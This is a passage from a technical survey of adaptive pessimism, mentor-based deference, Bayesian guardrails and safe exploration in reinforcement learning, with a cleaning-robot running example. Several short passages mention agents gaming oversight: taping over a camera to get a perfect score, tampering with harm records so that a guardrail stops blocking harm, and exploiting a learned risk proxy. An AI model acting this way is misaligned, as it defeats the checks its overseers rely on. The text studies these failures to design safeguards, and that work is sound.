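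The method, APE-V, trains several value functions, each representing a different hypothesis about the world. The agent weights them equally at first, then shifts weight towards those that predict well. It measures each function's *Bellman error*, the gap between the value predicted before a step and the reward received plus the value predicted afterwards. If a function predicts 10 points from a room, and the agent earns 2 and the function then predicts 5 more, the error is 3. The agent multiplies each function's weight by e^(−error²), so if two functions have errors of 0.5 and 1.5 on the first step, the first ends up with about seven times the weight of the second.

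In the room with four doors, the agent could often get out even if only one of its value functions was correct for the picture. After training on 1,000 mazes, it solved 79% of new mazes and a pessimistic agent solved 75%, a gap within the margin of error. After training on 200 mazes, the gap was clearer, at 31% against 23%. Ghosh and colleagues call the improvement on a standard set of simulated robot tasks relatively minor. They suggest that the logs for those tasks are rarely consistent with several distinct hypotheses, so the agent has little to choose between.

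While APE-V adapts which hypothesis the agent trusts, the agent in *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kumar and Levine, 2022) adapts how pessimistic it is. It learns a range of value estimates for each action, one for every *δ* between 0 and 1. The estimate at *δ* is the highest number that the action's true value reaches with probability at least 1 − *δ*, so a small *δ* gives a low, cautious estimate and a large *δ* gives a bolder one.

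In a single-step task, the estimate is the action's average result in the log minus *α*√(ln(1/*δ*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of times the action appears in the log and *α* is a constant. Suppose the cleaning robot's log contains 100 uses of soap and four uses of a new cleaning fluid, and *α* = 1.

| Product | Uses in the log | Average result | Cautious estimate (*δ* = 0.05) | Bold estimate (*δ* = 0.5) |
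|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soap | 100 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| New fluid | 4 | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

At *δ* = 0.05 the robot uses soap, and at *δ* = 0.5 it uses the fluid. In longer tasks, the penalty applies at every step. Hong and colleagues prove that the resulting estimates are valid lower bounds in environments small enough that every situation can be listed. It is not yet known whether this still holds when a neural network produces the estimates.

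### How the agent chooses its level

During use, the agent keeps a probability for each level of *δ* and acts on a level drawn from those probabilities. The probabilities should favour levels whose estimates have fitted recent observations, but the formula as printed makes each level's probability proportional to the sum of its squared Bellman errors, which favours levels that fitted worse. With two levels whose sums are 1 and 9, the formula gives the second a probability of 90%, even though it predicted worse.

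This is almost certainly a misprint. Hong and colleagues describe the quantity as a stand-in for a log-likelihood and credit the idea to Ghosh and colleagues, whose formula has a minus sign. When the formula includes that sign and an exponential, the better level gets 99.97%. The experiments also fit the corrected formula, because the agent became bolder in a world that was safer than its log.

Even the corrected rule favors bold levels when the world behaves exactly as the log suggests, because cautious estimates are deliberately too low and so have larger errors. Suppose the robot gives a cautious level, *δ* = 0.05, and a bold one, *δ* = 0.5, equal probability. It then uses soap 100 times, with the usual average result of 0.5. The cautious estimate is 0.17 too low each time and the bold one 0.08 too low. Over 100 uses, this makes the bold level ten times as probable as the cautious one.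 The robot now uses the new fluid on about nine floors in ten, although it has learned nothing about the fluid.

If the fluid ruins floors and earns 0, each use shifts the odds back towards caution by a factor of only about 1.26. The robot has to ruin ten floors before the two levels are equally probable again. The neural-network version calculates its penalty differently, so the size of this effect would differ. The cause remains because one value of *δ* governs every action, whether the robot has done it 100 times or four.

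A separate *δ* for each kind of situation would reduce the problem. Hong and colleagues propose another safeguard for agents that keep training during use. The agent also learns upper bounds, and it picks the action with the highest upper bound among those whose lower bounds are at least *β* times the best lower bound. At *δ* = 0.5, with *β* = 0.7, soap's lower bound of 0.42 is 86% of the fluid's 0.48, so the robot can consider both. At *δ* = 0.05, the fluid's lower bound is only about a tenth of soap's, so the robot can't use the fluid, even if it would turn out to be better. The designer still has to choose *β* in advance.

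### A test in a world that became safer

Hong and colleagues first tested the method on an eight-by-eight grid with walls and lava. The agent slipped in an unintended direction 30% of the time in the training data but only 15% of the time during deployment, which made short paths near the lava a better choice. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a standard method with fixed pessimism, still took the longer path when its penalty was large. The adaptive agent became less cautious over ten attempts and found the short path.

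This experiment tests adaptation only when the agent is too cautious, which wastes some time but can be corrected. If the slip rate had risen from 30% to 45%, the agent would have needed to become *more* cautious, and its clearest evidence might have been falling into the lava. In the experiment, a fall only ended the reward for that attempt and the agent started again, but a deployed robot may not get a second attempt.

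The larger test used 17 Atari games and three logs from an earlier agent's training. Two were random samples of 1% and 5% of that agent's experience, and the third was the first 10%, when the agent still played badly. A score of 0 means random play, and 100 is the score of a well-known early game-playing agent.

| Training log | CQL (fixed pessimism) | New method, *δ* fixed | New method, *δ* adapted |
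|---|---|---|---|
| 1% sample | 56.9 | 56.2 | 59.1 |
| 5% sample | 105.7 | 105.9 | 110.1 |
| First 10% | 65.8 | 64.7 | 77.8 |

On the 1% sample, the 95% intervals are 51.8 to 65.6 for the adaptive agent and 52.5 to 61.2 for CQL, so the difference of 2.2 points could easily be chance. Comparing fixed with adapted *δ* best isolates the effect of adaptation, and those intervals also overlap on both random samples. Adapting gives a clear gain only on the log of early, poor play, but an older method that averages several estimates instead of penalizing uncertainty scored 73.8 on that log without adapting. Much of the gain may therefore come from being less pessimistic, which a designer could have arranged beforehand.

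The results support adaptation as a way to recover performance lost to excessive pessimism. They provide no evidence that an agent will become more cautious soon enough when it needs to, because the games did not become more dangerous between training and use, and losing a life in Atari does no lasting damage.

### Later work on adjustable pessimism

Research since then has mostly moved towards less pessimism. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that training should keep a range of actions available to an agent that will continue learning during use. If training reduces an action's probability almost to zero, the agent may never discover that the action was good. They want agents that remember what has happened, try uncertain actions, and correct themselves. They accept that some pessimism may still be necessary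 and note that an agent can adjust it during use. They acknowledge that removing the penalty brings back the original problem of overestimating untried actions.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) replaces the penalty with a Bayesian model of possible worlds. Ni and colleagues report that planning far enough ahead with this model can limit the overestimation.

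*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides the most direct evidence against choosing the level in advance. The researchers trained 100 policies from each of four logs of simulated robots. From each set of 100, they picked an optimistic and a pessimistic policy before seeing the next task, then trained both on that task for another 100,000 steps. Which policy did better depended on the task. This favours adapting, but the researchers measured success by reward, and nothing in the comparison was irreversible.

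Ni and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks rarely measure whether an agent improves through later experience. They propose scoring agents over several consecutive attempts, both in environments that match the log and in changed ones. Designers would learn much more about safety from such a benchmark if some of the changed environments were more dangerous than the log and some harms lasted from one attempt to the next.

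### A fixed rule and a shrinking set of models

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* also shows that many pessimistic methods amount to planning for the worst case over some set of possible worlds. An agent can build that set explicitly and let evidence shrink it. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealized agent that does this. It works as follows:

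1. The agent assigns a probability to every world-model it can represent, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each observation.
2. It ranks the models from most to least probable and keeps adding them to a set until their combined probability exceeds *β*.
3. It rates each plan by the lowest value that any model in the set predicts for it, and chooses the plan with the best rating.

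The designer chooses a fixed *β*. Suppose *β* = 0.95 and the cleaning robot has three models of the new fluid. In the first, the fluid cleans well and is worth 0.9; in the second, it leaves streaks and is worth 0.4; in the third, it dissolves the varnish and is worth 0. Soap is worth 0.5 in all three. The robot initially assigns the models probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first two add up to 0.9, which is less than *β*, so the robot keeps all three models, rates the fluid at its lowest value, 0, and uses soap.

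Suppose the owner uses the fluid several times while the robot watches, and the floor comes out well each time. A good result is twice as likely under the first model as under either of the others.

| Good results seen | Probabilities of the three models | Models kept | Worst case for the fluid | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 3 | 0 | Soap |
| 1 | 0.75, 0.19, 0.06 | 3 | 0 | Soap |
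| 2 | 0.86, 0.11, 0.04 | 2 | 0.4 | Soap |
| 3 | 0.92, 0.06, 0.02 | 2 | 0.4 | Soap |
| 4 | 0.96, 0.03, 0.01 | 1 | 0.9 | Fluid |

An ordinary Bayesian agent would average the three models, value the fluid at 0.66 and use it at once. The pessimistic agent waits for four good results. No amount of success with soap would have changed its choice, because all three models predict the same results for soap. It therefore avoids the weakness in the corrected rule for *δ*, where uneventful work with soap made the robot bolder about the fluid.

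The table also shows how much risk *β* = 0.95 allows. After two good results, the robot stops considering the model in which the fluid dissolves the varnish, even though it still gives that model a probability of about 4%. With *β* = 0.999, it would keep that model until the eighth good result. Each good result halves that model's odds relative to the first model, so a much stricter setting requires only a few more observations, though someone has to supply them.

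### When the agent defers

The robot in the example learned about the fluid only because the owner used it. On its own, it would have used soap forever and never learned about the fluid. Cautious agents in general face this problem, so Cohen and Hutter give the agent a *mentor*, a human or a known-safe policy that can choose an action in its place.

Before each action, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities. It calculates *X*, the value of letting that mentor act in that world, and *Y*, the worst-case value of its own best plan. It also draws a random positive number *Z*, for example uniformly between 0 and 2. It defers to the mentor if *X* is greater than *Y* + *Z*, or if *Y* is 0, which means that every plan open to it could be worthless.

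Suppose the robot is sure that the owner would use the fluid. The robot's own best plan, soap, has a worst-case value of 0.5. With probability 0.6 it draws the model in which the fluid is worth 0.9, and the difference of 0.4 exceeds *Z* one time in five, so it defers in 12% of decisions. As good results accumulate, this rises to 18% because the robot becomes more confident that the owner knows something useful. The four demonstrations take about 26 decisions on average. After the fourth, the robot uses the fluid itself and has no reason to ask under any model.

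Cohen and Hutter prove that under this arrangement, with probability 1, the value of the agent's own policy is at least as high as the mentor's in the long run, and the probability of deferring falls to zero. These results don't establish whether it is desirable for an agent's deference to disappear as it becomes more certain.

The results assume that the agent's models of the world include the true world, that its models of the mentor include the mentor's true policy, and that actual rewards never fall below some positive minimum. They set no limit on how long the agent might defer to the mentor, so it could do so for a million years. The agent also cannot run as defined, except with very simple sets of models, because it would have to update and plan with more models than any computer can handle.

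The comparison with the mentor also has a gap, which Plaut and colleagues later pointed out in guarantees of this kind. It compares the reward that the agent and the mentor would each get *from the agent's current position*. If the agent has already burned down the house it was supposed to clean, it can easily match the mentor, since neither can clean the house any more. The case for the agent's safety therefore depends on a different theorem.

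### Respecting precedent

That theorem covers any event that has never happened before, whether or not the designers thought of it. With a probability that approaches 1 as *β* approaches 1, the agent will never cause such an event unless the mentor has already caused it.

The proof uses a pessimistic model that behaves exactly like the true world until the event happens and gives no reward from then on. Until then, the pessimistic model and the true one predict every observation equally well, so no evidence can make the pessimistic model less probable relative to the true one. If *β* is high enough, the pessimistic model therefore stays in the agent's set. Any plan that would cause the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or defers to the mentor.

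Taping over the camera is an event of this kind. No cleaner in the robot's experience has done it, so some model in the set predicts that all reward will end if the robot does. The robot therefore leaves the lens alone, even though tape would give it a perfect camera score and nobody has told it that tape is forbidden. But the robot learns what it may do from the mentor's behavior, including the mentor's bad habits, so if the mentor has swept crumbs under the rug even once, this safeguard no longer stops the robot from doing the same.

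The agent respects the precedent with probability at least 1 − (1 − *β*)/*w*, where *w* is the twin's initial probability. A strong guarantee therefore requires *β* to be very close to 1 when *w* is small. If *w* is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires *β* = 0.99999999. At *β* = 0.95, there is no guarantee unless *w* is above 5%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first. This makes the true model and its twin more probable, so a less extreme *β* is enough.

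The event must also be simple enough for the agent's models to detect within their limits on computing time and memory. If no model can represent a particular kind of harm, no twin will predict it. This is the familiar objection that Bayesian agents cannot allow for possibilities outside their list of models. Planning for the worst case makes better use of the models on the list, but it doesn't add the missing ones.

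The theorem also does not keep the agent's habits close to the mentor's. Cohen and Hutter describe a mentor who chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin, although one earns 1 and the other 1/2. The agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time, however high *β* is, and an observer will eventually notice the difference. The difference is welcome here, but it might not be in other cases, because the agent could make a routine of something the mentor does rarely. A quantilizer has roughly the opposite strength. It limits how much more often the agent takes any action, but does not ensure that a mentor does something before the agent does.

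### Asking for help without a list of worlds

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) replace the list of possible worlds with a measure of similarity. At each step the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Every action has some chance of causing an irreparable disaster, and the agent tries to maximize its chance of finishing every step without one. It never observes these risks, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers.

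The key assumption is that advice carries over between similar situations. If the agent copies what the mentor did in another situation, the added risk is at most a constant *L* times the distance between the two situations. A robot that has learned how to clean an oak table can probably clean a walnut one, but it should be less sure about a marble one.

This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, an agent is almost certain to cause a disaster if the share of steps in which it asks for help shrinks toward zero, even if the mentor never would cause one. For example, suppose situations lie on a line from 0 to 1 that is divided into 10,000 sections, and knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the agent choose in the next. With *L* = 1, a single wrong action carries at most a 1 in 20,000 risk of disaster. But if the agent asks only 1,000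 times in a million steps, it has to guess in at least nine out of ten sections. These risks add up, and its chance of avoiding disaster over the million steps is less than 1 in 10,000.

The agent can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. It runs a standard learning algorithm that gives more weight to candidate policies that agree with the mentor's answers, and it requests some of those answers at random times. Before acting, it finds the most similar situation in which the mentor took the action it is about to take. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor. The threshold for "too different" stays fixed throughout the run, but the agent asks less often as the mentor's answers cover more of the situations it meets.

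With this algorithm, the share of steps in which the agent asks and its extra risk compared with the mentor both approach zero as the number of steps grows, at a rate that depends on *n*, the number of features that describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the upper bound on the share of steps with a question is *T*^(−1/(4*n* + 2)) after *T* steps. After a million steps, the bound is 10% for one feature and 72% for ten. With ten features, it would take 10^42 steps to reach 10%. Real situations may be easier than the worst case, but the theorem gives little assurance that a robot in an ordinary house would stop asking within its lifetime.

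An agent can avoid disaster without being useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn reward in a world where some mistakes are permanent. It begins with an example of two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot tell them apart from experience, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result without help. With a mentor and the similarity assumption, the agent's average shortfall per step and the rate at which it asks for help both approach zero.

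This guarantee fixes the gap in the earlier comparison. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with a mentor who started from the same *initial* position, so an agent that burns down the house now counts as a failure. However, the agent can only be expected to match its mentor. An agent with an earlier design by Vanessa Kosoy can outperform its mentor and approach the best possible reward if the mentor is always safe and sometimes takes the best action. That design requires a finite number of situations and a finite list of possible worlds.

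### Bounds on harm from Bayesian beliefs

In the designs so far, the agent that pursues the reward also applies the caution. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) separates these roles. An agent of any kind proposes an action, and a *guardrail* rejects it if the estimated probability of harm exceeds a limit. The guardrail uses the highest estimate that any plausible theory of the world gives.

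The guardrail ranks theories by probability and treats a theory as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction *α* of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. With beliefs of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the fractions are 100%, 33% and 10%, so all three theories are plausible at *α* = 0.05. With beliefs of 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01, the fractions are 100%, 3% and 1%, so only the first theory is plausible. In both cases the rule gives the same set as Cohen and Hutter's at *β* = 0.95, and the robot's guardrail would forbid the new fluid at first and allow it later.

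Bengio and colleagues prove that if *α* is less than *d* times the initial probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − *d* the guardrail never underestimates the risk of any action. This is because evidence rarely lowers the true theory's probability by much. The chance that this probability ever falls below *d* times its starting value is at most *d*. The theorem holds even if the agent's behaviour changes as it learns, which matters because an agent's choices affect what data it collects.

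The researchers tested the guardrail on a simulated game with ten slot machines. Each machine's average payout depended on ten known yes-or-no features and on a hidden list of which features counted. A payout above a certain level made the machine explode and ended the game, so the agent's goal of high payouts conflicted with safety. Each game lasted at most 25 turns, and they ran 10,000 games at each setting.

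When *α* was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost everything, and the agent rarely died but earned little. When *α* was close to 1, the guardrail rejected very little and the agent died often. At values in between, the guardrail performed much like a simpler one that averages the risk over all theories, though sometimes with less reward and more deaths. The experiment therefore gives no clear reason to prefer a worst-case estimate of risk over the ordinary Bayesian average.

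It also shows how small *α* must be for the theorem to give a strong guarantee. The hidden list had 1,024 possible values, all equally likely at the start. For a 99% guarantee, *α* must be below about 0.00001, where the guardrail blocks nearly every action. The values of *α* that let the agent play a useful game are too large for the theorem to guarantee anything.

A limit on the risk of each action can also allow a much higher risk over a whole game. Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many deaths when the limit was 10%, because an agent that takes a 10% risk on each of 25 turns has a 93% chance of dying. To keep the total below 1%, the limit per turn would have to be about 0.04%. The safe setting for a responsive guardrail, like that for a quantilizer, therefore depends on how many more actions the agent will take.

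All of this assumes that the true theory is among those considered. Bengio and colleagues note that if it isn't, and the observations are independent, belief converges on whichever theories best predict the data. Such a theory might predict years of ordinary cleaning very accurately and be wrong about the one chemical reaction that matters. The guardrail would then relax because its beliefs had converged, even though the theory was false.

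Records of harm raise a similar problem. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when someone records it. While the records are accurate, both theories make the same predictions, so no observation can distinguish them. With a small enough *α*, the guardrail keeps both theories, and if the first counts tampering with the records as a harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. But if the records become inaccurate, the false entries count as evidence for the second theory, and a guardrail that relies on that theory will no longer block unrecorded harm.

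Bengio and colleagues also leave open how to make the estimates fast enough to use and how to correct for their errors. In practice a neural network would have to estimate the risks, and its output would be one more proxy that an agent could exploit.

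## Safe exploration and the evidence that caution prevents

If no mentor tries the new fluid first, a cautious robot has to test it and risks causing the harm it is trying to rule out. Researchers working on *safe exploration* look for ways to expand what a system may do in small steps, starting from what it has already shown to be safe.

### A certified set that grows

SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) presented in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, searches for a system's best setting while trying never to test one whose result falls below a fixed minimum. The designer supplies the minimum, at least one setting that is already known to be safe, and a *Lipschitz constant*, which limits how fast the result can change from one setting to the next. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

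1. It computes a lower and an upper confidence bound on the result at each setting. For this it uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which nearby settings have similar results.
2. It takes the lower bound at each certified setting and subtracts the largest drop that the Lipschitz constant allows over the distance to a new setting. If the remainder is at least the minimum, it certifies the new setting.
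3. It looks at the certified settings that might be the best and those that might help to certify others. Among these, it tests the one with the widest gap between its bounds.

Suppose the cleaning robot is adjusting its brush speed, and a sensor scores the condition of the varnish. The score must stay at 1 or above. At speed 10, the lower bound on the score is 2, and the score changes by at most 0.5 per unit of speed. The score therefore cannot fall below 1 within 2 units of speed 10, so the algorithm certifies speeds from 8 to 12. If more tests at speed 10 raise the lower bound to 2.4, the safe distance grows to 2.8 units.

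Repeating the same test soon adds little. If the average score at speed 10 is 3, raising the lower bound from 2 to 2.4 takes nearly three times as many tests, and even knowing the exact average would extend the safe distance only to 4. The robot learns more by testing near the edge of the certified range. If tests at speed 12 give a lower bound of 1.8, it can go up to speed 13.6.

These edge tests often have low expected scores. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler method that always tests the most promising certified setting. On 100 random functions, with 100 starting points each, the simpler method did worse on average because it sometimes ignored low-scoring settings at the edge and got stuck. So even inside a safe set, an agent has to choose some tests for the information they provide rather than for their expected result.

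With high probability, SafeOpt never tests an unsafe setting and eventually comes close to the best setting it can safely reach, which may not be the best overall. If every speed between 15 and 18 damages the varnish, the robot will never try 20, even though 20 is excellent, and no algorithm with the same information could certify it as safe.

Sui and colleagues also ran SafeOpt on recorded film ratings and on recorded muscle responses from rats with spinal cord injuries. It very rarely chose an option below the minimum, while a standard method without the restriction soon did. The film test was demanding because the minimum was the average rating. A poor film does no lasting harm, but even rare failures could matter in settings where a bad choice does.

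The guarantee holds only if the assumed Lipschitz constant is not too low. If the varnish score can actually change by 1 per unit of speed, it might be 0 at speed 12, which the algorithm has certified as safe. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) describes the constant as safety-critical and typically unknown. According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), some popular variants of SafeOpt don't use it when they compute the safe set. They can rely on the Gaussian process's confidence bounds instead, but those bounds also depend on how smooth the designer assumes the function is.

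*Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) presents a newer algorithm that still needs a safe starting point and a Lipschitz constant. Like SafeOpt, it never revokes a setting's certification as safe. This is reasonable if the environment stays the same, but a robot that moved to a house with softer varnish would still treat every setting certified in the old house as safe.

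### Paying for trials with past performance

SafeOpt requires every trial to meet the minimum, but many businesses can tolerate a few bad trials. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) imagine a company that wants to try new website designs but must never let its total earnings fall more than 10% below what the current design would have earned.

The company's budget for trials is its total earnings so far minus 90% of what the current design would have earned. After 100 rounds with the current design, which earns 1 per round, the budget is 10. A trial that earns nothing reduces the budget by 0.9, so the company can run 11 such trials. It will then have earned 100 in 111 rounds, just above the required 99.9.

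The algorithm, Conservative UCB, first picks the design with the highest upper confidence bound. It then uses lower confidence bounds to check whether the budget would stay at or above zero if that design did badly. If the budget would fall below zero, the algorithm shows the current design for another round. Each trial uses less of the budget as evidence accumulates. Once the company is confident that a new design earns at least 0.8, each trial uses only 0.1, so the same budget of 10 allows 100 trials.

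This protection adds regret that is, ignoring logarithmic factors, at most proportional to the number of new designs divided by the allowance. Halving the allowance from 10% to 5% therefore doubles this bound. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. In simulations with a 10% allowance, where the default earned 0.5 and the best alternative 0.6, their algorithm eventually did almost as well as one with no restriction.

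The budget protects the running total but not any particular round. After a million safe rounds worth 1 each, it would permit 111,111 worthless rounds in a row, so a long good record allows a very large failure. The method also assumes that no option earns less than zero on average. If a trial could lose 1,000, the company would need about 10,000 safe rounds before the budget allowed one, and those rounds would not make the loss any smaller.

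*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that returning to the default policy may not immediately rebuild the exploration budget, because an experiment can leave the system in a worse situation. A robot that has flooded the kitchen while experimenting will get less out of its old routine than if it had never experimented. This problem doesn't arise on a website where one visitor's experience doesn't change what the next visitor sees.

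### Pessimism about cost, optimism about reward

Constrained reinforcement learning measures harm separately from performance. The agent maximizes a reward while keeping a *cost*, such as the number of scratches, below a limit. It can then be optimistic about the reward of unfamiliar actions, which encourages it to try them, and pessimistic about their cost, which stops it from trying any that might push the cost over the limit.

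*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) presents DOPE+, an algorithm that starts with a baseline policy whose expected cost is known to be below the limit. To estimate the cost of other policies, it adds two margins to the average recorded cost, one for noise and one for errors in its model of what happens next. Both margins shrink as the agent gains experience. With high probability, no policy it uses exceeds the limit in any episode.

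Some earlier algorithms limited only the total across episodes, so a robot allowed one scratch per afternoon could cause none on Monday and two on Tuesday. DOPE+ rules out a policy whose expected number of scratches on Tuesday is two, though two can still happen by chance.

The bound on the agent's regret is inversely proportional to the gap between the limit and the baseline's cost. With a limit of one scratch per afternoon, the bound is five times higher if the baseline causes 0.9 scratches than if it causes 0.5. The margins in the proof are also too large to be practical. Even in a task with only ten situations, two actions and five steps per episode, they exceed the largest possible cost throughout a run of a million episodes, so only the baseline would pass. The theorem shows how the regret from safe learning scales, but an agent that used those margins would hardly explore.

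For larger tasks, a neural network can estimate the danger. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trains a *safety critic* to overestimate the probability that an action leads to failure. The agent draws an action from its policy and draws again if the critic's estimate is above a threshold. If 100 draws are all above the threshold, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimate.

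The threshold is the difference between the allowed failure rate and the recent one, multiplied by a constant such as 0.01. With that constant and an allowed rate of 10%, the threshold is 0.0006 after a period with 4% failures and 0.0001 after one with 9%. In five simulated robot domains, the method cut the failure rate by up to half compared with earlier methods and performed about as well at the task. But the agent becomes stricter only after it has failed more often. Bharadhwaj and colleagues say that an agent can't avoid failure altogether if it learns about danger only by failing.

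Too much pessimism about cost can steer an agent away from even the safe option. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) describe a maze with two paths. On the short path, a guard occasionally appears and imposes a very high cost. The long path has a fixed, acceptable cost. An agent that judged policies by their worst outcomes should have taken the long path, but when the guard was rare enough, it took neither. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to the agent overestimating the long path's cost and never exploring enough to correct the estimate.

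Their algorithm, ORAC, explores with optimistic estimates of both reward and cost, and gives cost more weight when the estimated cost exceeds the limit. It found the long path and improved the balance of reward and cost in simulated robot tasks and in managing a building's energy. However, an agent that assumes unfamiliar places have low cost will sometimes enter high-cost ones, so ORAC is better suited to training in a simulator than to learning in a real house.

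### The turn-off phenomenon

Control engineers faced the same problem decades earlier. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) traces it to Alexander Feldbaum's 1960 work on *dual control*. Feldbaum pointed out that a controller of an uncertain system needs both *probing*, to learn how the system responds, and *caution*, to keep it stable, and that too much of either interferes with the other.

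*Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Klenske and Hennig, 2015) shows how caution can prevent learning in a very simple system. To apply this to the cleaning robot, suppose it is 10 cm to one side of its intended path. A steering command *u* moves it sideways by *b* × *u* cm, plus a random slip with a variance of 1. After a repair, the robot hardly knows which way a command will move it. Its estimate of *b* is *m* = 0.01, with a variance of *v* = 1.

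If the robot is *x* cm off course, the command that minimizes the expected squared distance after one step is −*mx*/(*m*² + *v*). A larger variance *v* makes this command smaller. After a command *u*, the variance falls to *v*/(1 + *u*²*v*), so the robot learns less from a smaller command.

Suppose the repair reversed the steering, so that *b* is really −1. The table, which leaves out the random slips, compares this cautious rule with one that treats the estimate as exact and one that starts with a deliberate test.

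| Rule | First command | Variance afterwards | Distance off course after one command | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the estimate | −1,000 | 0.000001 | 1,010 cm | 0.0 cm |
| Cautious | −0.1 | 0.99 | 10.1 cm | 10.1 cm |
| Test first, then cautious | −3 | 0.1 | 13 cm | 0.1 cm |

Acting on the estimate as if it were correct sends the robot ten metres in the wrong direction. The cautious robot barely moves, learns almost nothing, and then gives a command of practically zero. If the wheels' response also drifts enough to add 0.01 to the variance at each step, the variance returns to 1.00 and the estimate is as uncertain as before. Random slips will sometimes shift the estimate and restart the learning.

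This is the *turn-off phenomenon*, which Wittenmark described in an early report, *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control* (1971). The lecture slides in DTU Compute's *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2025) conclude that cautious controllers suit systems whose parameters are constant or nearly so, but are unsuitable for time-varying systems in general. This is a problem for responsive caution, because a changing environment is one of the main reasons to adjust a setting during use.

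The quantilizer has a milder version of this problem. At *q* = 1, an average of one action in a hundred comes from the top 1% of the reference distribution, while at *q* = 0.01 all of them do. The cautious setting, *q* = 1, therefore still collects evidence about those actions, but a hundred times more slowly.

### What probing costs

Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, measured the benefit of deliberate probing. They compared five controllers on seven two-step problems, using 10,000 simulated runs to evaluate each first command. In one problem, the initial estimate of the system's response was exactly zero. Four controllers did nothing on the first step and had an average loss of 24.10. The fifth, which took the value of future information into account, acted on the first step and had a loss of 18.70, close to the lowest possible, 17.60.

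In the other six problems, the probing controller's costs were between 0.6% and 7.6% higher than those of a simple cautious controller. Ordinary control already revealed something about the system in these problems, and the information could be used only once because there were only two steps. Probing is most valuable when an agent would otherwise learn nothing and has a long time to use what it finds out.

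Calculating the ideal amount of probing is intractable in general. Designers can instead add random disturbances, set a minimum size for commands, or give the controller a bonus for reducing uncertainty. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) shows that for linear systems with quadratic costs, a bonus keeps the calculation about as simple as ordinary control. Naveed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, object that methods using a bonus are sensitive to its size and may keep rewarding information that no longer helps.

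More seriously, a probe can do permanent damage. The test command in the table took the robot from 10 cm to 13 cm off course before it could correct itself, so if a staircase began 12 cm off course, the robot would fall down it.

Naveed and colleagues' method, Dual-gatekeeper, checks informative manoeuvres before permitting them. The system generates several and pairs each with a backup plan. It discards a pair unless it can verify that both parts are safe under every possibility it has not ruled out. It also discards manoeuvres whose predicted cost exceeds a fixed limit on exploration. It then picks the remaining manoeuvre that is expected to yield the most information soonest. If none remain, it follows a backup or continues with its previous plan.

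Suppose the robot knows that *b* is between −2 and 2 and that a slip never exceeds 1 cm. From 10 cm off course, any command up to 0.5 in size will keep it within 12 cm. A command of −0.5 with no slip would move it to 10.5 cm, and the robot could conclude only that *b* is at most 1. Safe probes near an edge therefore reveal little. From 11 cm, a slip alone could take the robot to the edge, so no command passes the check and the robot is right to stay where it is.

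Naveed and colleagues demonstrate the method on a quadrotor drone with unknown air drag and a racing car with unknown tyre grip. For the car, they check safety on sampled cases, so the guarantee is only probabilistic. In both examples, the budget limits the predicted cost of exploration, but the actual cost may be higher.

A test also justifies less risk when the harm it could cause is irreversible. Suppose an afternoon's cleaning is worth 0.5 with soap and 0.55 with the new fluid, if the fluid is harmless. With 200 afternoons left, finding that the fluid is harmless gains 10 in total. If a harmful fluid would spoil only one afternoon, the test risks losing 0.5 and is worthwhile on average as long as the probability of harm is below about 95%. If a harmful fluid would ruin the floor permanently, the test risks losing 100, and the probability of harm has to be below about 9%.

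With 2,000 afternoons left, the first figure rises to 99.5% and the second stays at 9%. A long future justifies more probing if the damage from mistakes is temporary, but not if it is permanent, because the loss from permanent damage grows as fast as the gain. The robot would also need to know the probability of harm, which the test was supposed to reveal.

One safeguard is to allow only actions from which the agent can recover. Sui and colleagues note that an earlier method of this kind, by Moldovan and Abbeel, isn't guaranteed to find a good policy, and that a safe policy doesn't always exist. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) restricts exploration to safe states that the system can reach and return from. Such methods protect only what the designer includes in the state. If a robot's model leaves out a vase, the robot can break the vase, return to its charging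 dock, and still count as fully recovered.

### The assumptions in an open environment

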